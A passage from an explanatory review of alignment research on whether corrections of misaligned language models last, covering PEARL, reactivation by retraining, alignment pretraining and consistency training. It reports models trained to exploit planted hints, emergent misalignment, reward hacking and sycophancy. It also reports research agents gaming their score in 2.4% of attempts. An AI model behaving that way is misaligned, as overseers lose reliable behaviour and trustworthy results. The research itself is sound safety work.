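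The broad organism, which has no such trigger, is GPT-OSS-20B trained on the 6,000 examples of insecure code from Betley's experiments. After this training, 29.5% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned.

The trigger affects how a developer can correct the model. To correct the narrow organism, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, paired with honest reasoning and the right answers. They had nothing so specific for the broad one, so they used 500 general questions, such as how to report tax fraud, paired with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

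The study compared three standard methods. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the good answers. Reinforcement learning, in this case a common version called GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. Unlearning makes the bad answers less likely, but could ruin the model. In Qwen3-4B, unlearning cut the exploit rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly.

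### How PEARL works

Shallow alignment leads to a weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning. Once a model nearly always starts its answers well, it gets no practice at recovering from a bad start. He and colleagues designed Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) to provide that practice.

First, the uncorrected organism answers each correction prompt 50 times, and the researchers keep the bad answers. The broad experiment produced an average of six bad answers per prompt. The researchers may then give the model a short supervised warm-up.

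In the main stage, the model answered each prompt from three starting points. One was the prompt alone, and the other two began the model's answer with the opening of a stored bad answer, cut off at a random point. In the broad experiment, the opening was up to 40 tokens long, and the model wrote eight continuations from each starting point. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from −1 (misaligned) to 1 (aligned), ignoring the bad opening. For the narrow organism, the score was 1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one.

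PEARL then compares each continuation with the others from the same starting point:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the score of one continuation, μ is the average score of its group and σ is the group's standard deviation. If one of four continuations recovers from a bad opening and scores 1 while the others score −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. A is then about 1.7 for the one that recovered and about −0.6 for each of the others. Training makes continuations with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all the scores in a group are nearly the same, PEARL discards the group because there is nothing to learn from it. Training never rewards or penalises the bad opening, because the model didn't choose it.

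The nearest human comparison is Marlatt's relapse prevention, in which patients plan how to stop after a first drink. Planning is a poor substitute for practice, but nobody would make a recovering drinker start drinking hundreds of times to practise stopping.

Qi and colleagues had already tried a simpler version of this idea. They trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer led the model to produce one 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's safety less than before, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still corrupt it. The paper by He and colleagues includes an adapted version, which uses supervised training to teach the model to follow a bad opening with a fixed sentence of second thoughts and then a good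 answer.

### Training on the bad data again

In the first kind of reactivation, the researchers retrained each corrected model on the data that had caused the fault. The table shows how often the broad organism gave misaligned answers afterwards, averaged over three runs. The 18,000 examples are the same 6,000 seen three times. The first row shows the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never learned the fault.

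| Correction | Before the bad data | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| Supervised training | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Supervised training from bad openings | 1.56% | 5.12% | 8.86% | 12.54% |
| Supervised training on secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 14.87% | 16.84% |
| Reinforcement learning, with warm-up | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
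| PEARL, with warm-up | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

All these corrections looked fairly successful before reactivation, so a developer who stopped testing there would have had little reason to expect such different results later. PEARL held up much better than the others. Training on secure code, which had quickly realigned GPT-4o in OpenAI's experiments, held up worst. The method that used bad openings without reinforcement learning did little better than plain supervised training, so training on bad openings is not enough by itself to make a correction last.

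The PEARL result held up in several checks. The same language model had rewarded PEARL's answers and judged the final test, so PEARL might only have learned to get high scores from that judge, but other judges also found very little misalignment. The result also held on the 48 questions that Betley's group had fixed in advance. On those questions, the misalignment rate after 18,000 bad examples was 2.0% for PEARL and 10.4% for supervised training.

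PEARL's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller than it appears in the table, because the warm-up made ordinary reinforcement learning less effective. Without the warm-up, and with as many attempts at each prompt as PEARL had, ordinary reinforcement learning had a misalignment rate of 1.50% after 18,000 bad examples, against 0.12% for PEARL, or twelve bad answers out of 800 against one. Most of the gain over supervised training therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning, with the bad openings adding a little more. In another model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning also kept misalignment to about 1–2%.

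These results are also evidence, though only indirect, against elasticity, which predicts that the most thoroughly aligned models revert fastest. Here the model with the least misalignment after correction reverted most slowly. The evidence is indirect because the bad data pushed the models towards a specific fault, not back towards pretraining.

### Where plain supervised training lasted better

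The narrow organism was harder to protect. The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B. The last column shows the rates after the second kind of reactivation, further training on unrelated data. The original model's rate was 26.1%.

| Correction | Right after correction | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
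| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

After 2,000 bad examples, PEARL still did better than the other methods, but its exploit rate had risen more than tenfold. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, it lost its lead. The exploit rate was about 7.5% with both PEARL and supervised training after 500 bad examples, but after 2,000 it was much lower with supervised training.

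The researchers suggest that supervised training did well because its examples dealt directly with the hints that triggered the cheating. That can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of examples gave it no advantage in GPT-OSS-20B. Perhaps the smaller model benefits more from imitating complete answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a warm-up failed in Qwen3-4B, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8% and halving the model's accuracy on questions without hints. A developer with a small model and a known trigger therefore has good reason to try supervised training first.

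### Training on something unrelated

Most developers won't retrain a corrected model on the data that corrupted it, so the second kind of reactivation is closer to ordinary practice. He and colleagues trained the corrected models on 6,000 worked solutions, half in mathematics and half in programming. In the narrow GPT-OSS-20B organism, this training raised the exploit rate from 5.9% to 11.1% in the version corrected with supervised training, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the version corrected with PEARL. Both rates roughly doubled, though PEARL's remained lower.

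The number of questions involved is small, since the models answer only a little over half of the test's 200 questions correctly without a hint. In a typical run, the number rose from about six or seven to twelve in models given supervised correction, and from two to five in models given PEARL. With three runs of each method, the difference between the methods is fairly convincing, but its exact size is uncertain.

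Other models reacted differently to the same training. In Qwen3-4B, the exploit rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5% in the version corrected with supervised training and from 1.6% to 4.0% in the version corrected with PEARL. In the Qwen model that reinforcement learning had failed to correct, the rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%, and accuracy on questions without hints doubled. Broad misalignment didn't return in GPT-OSS-20B, and in the version corrected with supervised training it fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. Harmless training can therefore bring a fault back, leave it about the same or reduce it.

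### Is it relapse, or an effect of any fine-tuning?

Suppose a man's drinking rises during a month when everyone in his town drinks more. He may have relapsed, or he may only have been affected like everyone else. To tell which, we need to know how much more his neighbours drank. Similarly, to tell whether further training has undone a model's correction, we need to give the uncorrected model the same training and compare how the two change.

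Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran this control in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They studied a tendency that models have without any deliberate bad training. If a user adds "I believe the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model often switches to B even when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Consistency training corrects this by teaching the model to respond the same way with and without the remark. They compared four versions of this training, which match the model's written answers, its activations, its attention (how much it draws on each part of the prompt), or how often it gives the suggested answer.

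They corrected Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with each version, then fine-tuned both the corrected and the original models for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The table shows how often a wrong suggestion changed a right answer.

| Model | What the correction matches | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the improvement lost | Share lost after subtracting the original's rise |
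|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Original, no correction | 49.0% | 58.9% | – | – |
| Gemma | Answers | 11.6% | 18.5% | 19% | −8% |
| Gemma | Activations | 24.1% | 33.0% | 36% | −4% |
| Gemma | Attention | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45% | 3% |
| Gemma | Answer rates | 9.1% | 19.9% | 27% | 2% |
| Llama | Original, no correction | 55.5% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Llama | Answers | 35.0% | 49.2% | 67% | −7% |
| Llama | Activations | 23.6% | 43.4% | 62% | 16% |
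| Llama | Attention | 27.4% | 42.7% | 54% | 3% |
| Llama | Answer rates | 4.2% | 19.2% | 29% | 1% |

The last column comes from the formula

share lost = [(c₁ − c₀) − (o₁ − o₀)] / (o₀ − c₀)

where c is the corrected model's rate, o is the original model's, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the harmless fine-tuning. Take the Gemma model with matched activations. The correction had lowered its rate by 24.9 points, from 49.0% to 24.1%. Fine-tuning then raised it by 8.9 points, so about 36% of the improvement seems to have been lost. But the same fine-tuning raised the original model's rate by 9.9 points. After subtraction, the corrected model did slightly better than expected, and nothing remains to call a relapse.

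The same is true of most of the other models. Only the Llama model with matched activations lost noticeably more than the original model's rise would explain, and with three runs its 16% could still be due to chance. Without the control, corrected models would have appeared to lose between a fifth and two-thirds of their improvement.

The subtraction assumes that fine-tuning should add the same number of percentage points to every model, which is doubtful when one starts at 4% and another at 56%. The Llama model with matched answer rates rose by 15 points, almost the same as the original. But it did relapse when measured by the odds of following a wrong suggestion, which rose more than fivefold, while the original's didn't quite double. Gupta and colleagues also report that some corrected models worsened more than the original on kinds of cue the correction hadn't covered, though the correction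 had been weak there to begin with and most of these comparisons were exploratory. Their results show that much of what looks like relapse may be an effect of any fine-tuning, but they don't rule out relapse.

A second test by the same researchers suggests that the old tendency does survive correction. They identified a few attention heads, which are components of the model, that carry the cue's influence to the answer. When they reset these heads to their state without the cue, 60–91% of the remaining cue-induced errors disappeared, compared with at most 12% when they reset randomly chosen heads. The correction seems to have weakened the cue's influence without removing the mechanism behind it, although the test covers only errors that the correction had failed to prevent.

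### What the control means for PEARL

He and colleagues don't report how training on 6,000 unrelated examples affected the original GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to follow hints. So the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% may be a relapse, or that training may make any model follow hints more often. PEARL's lower final rate is useful either way, since a developer cares more about how often the model cheats than about why.

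For the broad organism, the researchers did train the original model, which had never had the bad behaviour, on the same bad data. Its misalignment rose by 25 points, compared with only 11 points for the model that had undergone supervised correction. The corrected model was slower to learn the bad behaviour. The rabbits, by contrast, relearned an extinguished blink unusually fast. By this comparison, retraining on bad data measures how well a model resists corruption, and gives no sign that the old disposition had survived correction.

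The comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrected model had also seen 500 safe answers that the original hadn't. A better test would train the original model on those answers before the bad data. If it then resisted the bad data as well as the corrected model did, the resistance would come from the safe answers, not the earlier misalignment. If it resisted better, some of the old disposition had probably survived in the corrected model.

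### Repeated misaligning and realigning

When anyone can download a model, different people may corrupt and correct it several times. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They misaligned models by training them to answer harmful requests. As few as 13 examples, one for each category of harm, seriously weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 and of GLM-4, a Chinese model.

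In their main test of repeated training, the researchers misaligned Llama 3.1 with their own set of harmful questions and answers, then realigned it with a public safety dataset. They did this five times, testing the model on 1,900 harmful questions after each step. With each round, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after misalignment and more after realignment. Its general ability also declined modestly. The researchers expect the unsafe rates to level off, as they seemed to with two other datasets.

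One explanation is that each round of training leaves traces the next can't fully erase, so the model never fully returns to an earlier state. Another is that repeated fine-tuning makes a model worse at learning anything. The decline in general ability gives some support to the second explanation, but both could be true. Rao's *An Emergent Mirage* gives another reason for caution, because an accidental difference in answer length made one of its corrections look permanent.

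The training method may matter too. The researchers used ORPO in all five rounds, and it was the best of their six methods at misaligning models. DPO was generally the best at realigning them, though it somewhat reduced their general ability. Correcting the models with DPO might have left fewer unsafe answers, but the five-round test didn't include it.

Further correction can also make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to misalign Google's Gemma 2, and only ORPO succeeded. When they then tried to "realign" copies that the other methods had failed to misalign, three of the six realignment methods made them less safe.

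## Which methods keep a model's correction in place?

PEARL protects a correction by changing how the developer makes it. Other methods act earlier, in pretraining, or later, while someone trains the model on a new task. A developer can also test the model again after each stage of training and correct any unwanted behavior that has returned.

### Adding good examples to pretraining

If a model tends to revert towards its pretrained behaviour, as the elasticity theory holds, one remedy is to include examples of good conduct in the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch. They suspected that a model told it is an AI assistant will behave like the AI systems in its training text, many of which deceive people or seize power.

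Their test has 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had language models write thousands of stories, news articles and research papers about an AI in a similar situation. In one version of these documents the AI chooses well, and in the other it chooses badly. The documents made up about 1% of a model's training text. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

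| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which is convenient for developers because filtering so much text is hard.

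The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, on more than two million conversations. Under a system prompt calling the model helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a fault may be easier to train away if the model has seen many examples of it.

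The good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Developers can use them without retraining a model from scratch. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training led to a rate of bad choices of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% with about ten times as many documents throughout training.

To see whether the benefit would last, the researchers trained the finished models on another 1.9 million harmless conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions. All the models behaved roughly as they had after post-training. The ordinary model did not slide back towards its pretrained behaviour, although elasticity predicts that it should. This was a mild test, though, because the models had already been trained on the multiple-choice material. When the researchers instead trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial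 advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, and the good examples gave no consistent protection.

The evidence has other limits. The models only had to choose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning.

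### When later training contradicts the early examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what can undo such early training. They used larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters, and added their documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training.

The researchers invented a setting in which a model assigns one of five ships to a trade route. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit motive favour the same ship, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. When the two motives later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had determined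 how it understood the task.

They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher breaks the charter for profit. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect, with a few charter-following examples cutting the profit-trained model's preference for profit from 92% to 46%.

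Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even without contradictory examples. In a version of Google's Gemma 4, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning on examples, but by 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the more profitable ship.

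Training on text about a rule also did not reliably teach a model to apply it. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

These results are compatible with Tice's. In both studies, the effect of the early examples lasted through later training that was neutral about them, at least when that training consisted of worked examples, but training that contradicted them overrode it. But a rule about ships in a made-up world is probably easier to override than a disposition that millions of ordinary documents support. Baines and colleagues also warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies, which publish little about this stage of training.

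### Limiting what later training can change

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models control how the training runs but can't choose the customers' data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to use that control. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of bad answers, covering programming, law, medicine and security, and measured misalignment on general questions.

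The simplest defence is a penalty for departing from the original model. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers in the data. The defence adds a second term:

L = L_data(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ₀)

Here θ is the model in training, θ₀ is the original, L_data is the usual loss, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with base models. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used 0.1. A change now has to improve the model's fit to the new data by more than it adds to the penalty.

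The penalty applies equally to harmful and harmless departures from the original model. To show the drawback, the researchers made up an arithmetic task in which the symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. A model can learn this task only by giving answers the original model would be very unlikely to give, and with the penalty it learned almost nothing. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, scores rose slightly with the penalty.

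Preventative steering comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. To find the one for "evil", researchers have a model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one, and subtract the average activations of the helpful answers from those of the evil ones. They then add the vector at one layer during fine-tuning:

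h̃ = h + α · e

where h is the model's activations, e is the evil vector and α is the strength. It seems perverse to make a model more evil in order to keep it good. But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the added vector removes the need for the weights to shift in that direction to fit the data. After training, the developer takes the vector away, and the evil goes with it. Inoculation prompting has the same logic but uses an instruction in place of a vector.

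A third defence adds harmless conversations to the customer's data, in this case an extra 5%. The table compares the methods. Its first two columns are averages over the four bad datasets, and the last two show how well models learned harmless tasks.

| Defence | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Swapped arithmetic, correct | Mathematics by reinforcement learning, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
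| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Random harmless data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 38.5% | – |

Preventative steering prevented misalignment best, but it ruined reinforcement learning. In the mathematics test, steering left the smaller model solving far fewer problems than the 66.3% it solved before training. Even with steering at a fifth of the strength, the model learned nothing. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and a model with an evil vector added writes few answers worth rewarding. Inoculation prompting didn't have this problem, but it cut misalignment in the 7B model only to 11.5%.

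### Why selected data works better than random data

Training on most harmless conversations does little to counter a bad persona. A misaligned model and a good one might give much the same pancake recipe, so training on the recipe hardly favours either. But if a user asks whether to finish a course of antibiotics, a misaligned model may assign the sensible answer a low probability, so training on that answer directly counters the misalignment.

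Kaczér and colleagues looked for such examples by scoring each conversation in a large public collection:

s = (L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε)

L_good is the original model's average loss per token on the answer, L_bad is the same loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small number that stops very short answers from getting extreme scores. If the original's loss on an answer is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. If all the models have a loss of 1.0, the score is 0. The researchers kept the conversations with the highest scores.

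Many of those were refusals, which a misaligned model seldom gives. Training on too many refusals made models answer ordinary questions incoherently, so the researchers removed answers that began with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". With the remaining answers, misalignment after the medical data fell to 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for random data. After the security data, the two methods were almost equal, at 1.3% and 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

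The misaligned models used for scoring were not trained on the bad dataset under test, so a company could prepare its protective data before seeing a customer's data. It would have to score the whole collection once and then do about 5% more training each time.

Random questions with answers written by the original model made the answers almost as coherent as the selected data did. Random data written by other models did worse, and its source was apparently part of the reason.

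A more serious limitation of the selected data is that, on questions about the subject of the bad data, the protected models gave misaligned answers 36.3% of the time, about as often as the unprotected ones. The researchers count this as a success because they wanted to prevent broad misalignment while still letting a model learn its narrow task, but it is a failure for someone trying to keep a correction in place. When Dubiński and colleagues diluted bad data with good, they similarly found a model that gave dangerous advice to patients and good answers to everyone else.

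The penalty and steering reduced this narrow misbehaviour more, to 19.2% with the penalty and 22.8% with steering. But the penalty may protect a model only while it is being applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which a little further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread. None of the models in the comparison had ever needed correcting, so the results don't show whether these defences would protect a correction as well as they protect a model's original good conduct.

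### How consistency training can entrench a fault

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer when irrelevant features of a prompt change. It is attractive partly because the model generates the answers it is trained on, so nobody has to write the right ones. But if those answers are bad, the model may learn to give them more reliably.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this with seven kinds of consistency training on 108 model organisms. Two of the seven were also among the four methods that Gupta and colleagues compared. One trains a model to give matching answers with and without a misleading cue, and the other does the same for its activations. The table shows the average change in misaligned behaviour, in percentage points.

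| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researchers created it by training models on arithmetic problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right. In the other five methods, the model generates answers and trains on those it is most confident about, or on ones it has revised or scored itself. With these methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the runs, while emergent misalignment fell in 72%.

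One possible explanation is selection. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and it is always more confident in those. If it writes three answers and trains on the most confident one, it will train on a sycophantic answer unless all three are honest, so 87.5% of its new training data will be sycophantic. Africa and Mani prove more generally that choosing the highest-scoring answer increases a fault if higher-scoring answers tend to have more of it, and reduces the fault if they tend to have less.

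In most of their experiments, however, the score was only weakly related to misalignment, and training on a single unselected answer often reduced reward hacking just as much. They therefore think most of the effect comes from how the model's new training answers differ overall from its usual ones. Reward hacking took many forms and may have been easy to disrupt, whereas the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. But simple training on the model's own answers did not increase sycophancy, so the extra steps in the consistency methods must have contributed.

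This seems to conflict with Gupta's experiments, in which consistency training made models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. But Gupta's models had already had ordinary post-training and usually answered well when the user made no suggestion. Similarly, Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in versions of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, but barely changed it in versions that had also had post-training. They advise correcting a stable fault such as sycophancy before using consistency training.

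### What to test after each stage

Africa and Mani also advise developers to look for faults after consistency training as well as before it, and their results support this. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, their models averaged 0.003 before the training and 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only for reward hacking might have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in harmful compliance.

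Repeating the same test may not be enough. Dubiński and colleagues' results give a reason to also test prompts that resemble known bad data. Gupta and colleagues show that the position of a cue matters too. During training, they placed every misleading suggestion at the start of the prompt. When they tested suggestions in that position, all four of their methods removed most of the suggestions' influence. When the suggestions came at the end, the methods that matched activations or attention removed less than a tenth of it. Training with suggestions in several positions improved results at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the benefit at the start.

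The tests also included correct suggestions, which earlier evaluations had left out. The corrected models ignored these about as much as the wrong ones. They had learned to give suggestions less weight, but not to tell right ones from wrong ones. This would count as complete success on a test that used only wrong suggestions.

Tests should also measure what a model does, not only what it says about itself. After training on the 2% of contradictory examples, Baines's charter-trained model claimed in chat about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making a profit. Vaugrante and colleagues found a similar gap between talk and behaviour after realignment.

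### Automated correction

Repeated correction is practical only if it takes few resources. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether AI agents can do the work. They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault at a time to correct in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and leaking private information.

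Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests by how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

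The agents reduced all ten faults. The best-scoring methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the corrected models did better than the originals on almost every fault. On the seven faults for which human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one after about six hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

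In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over 60 hours. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on the auditor's measure of alignment. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these corrections would last, and they measured both the 65% and the 72% at a single point in time. They say they did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training most likely to follow in practice. The method also works only on faults that someone has already identified and can measure, so it could renew a known correction much more easily than find a new fault.

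The closest human parallel to retesting and re-correcting a model is the recovery check-up that former addiction patients have every three months. Experiments on models partly support the comparison, since later training can bring a fault back, a test can detect it, and a second correction may need little data. Repeated correction can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues' models lost some general ability over five rounds. Randomised trials have compared people who had the check-ups with people who didn't, but none of these model experiments made the equivalent comparison. That would mean training two copies of a corrected model on the same series of new tasks and correcting only one of them again along the way.
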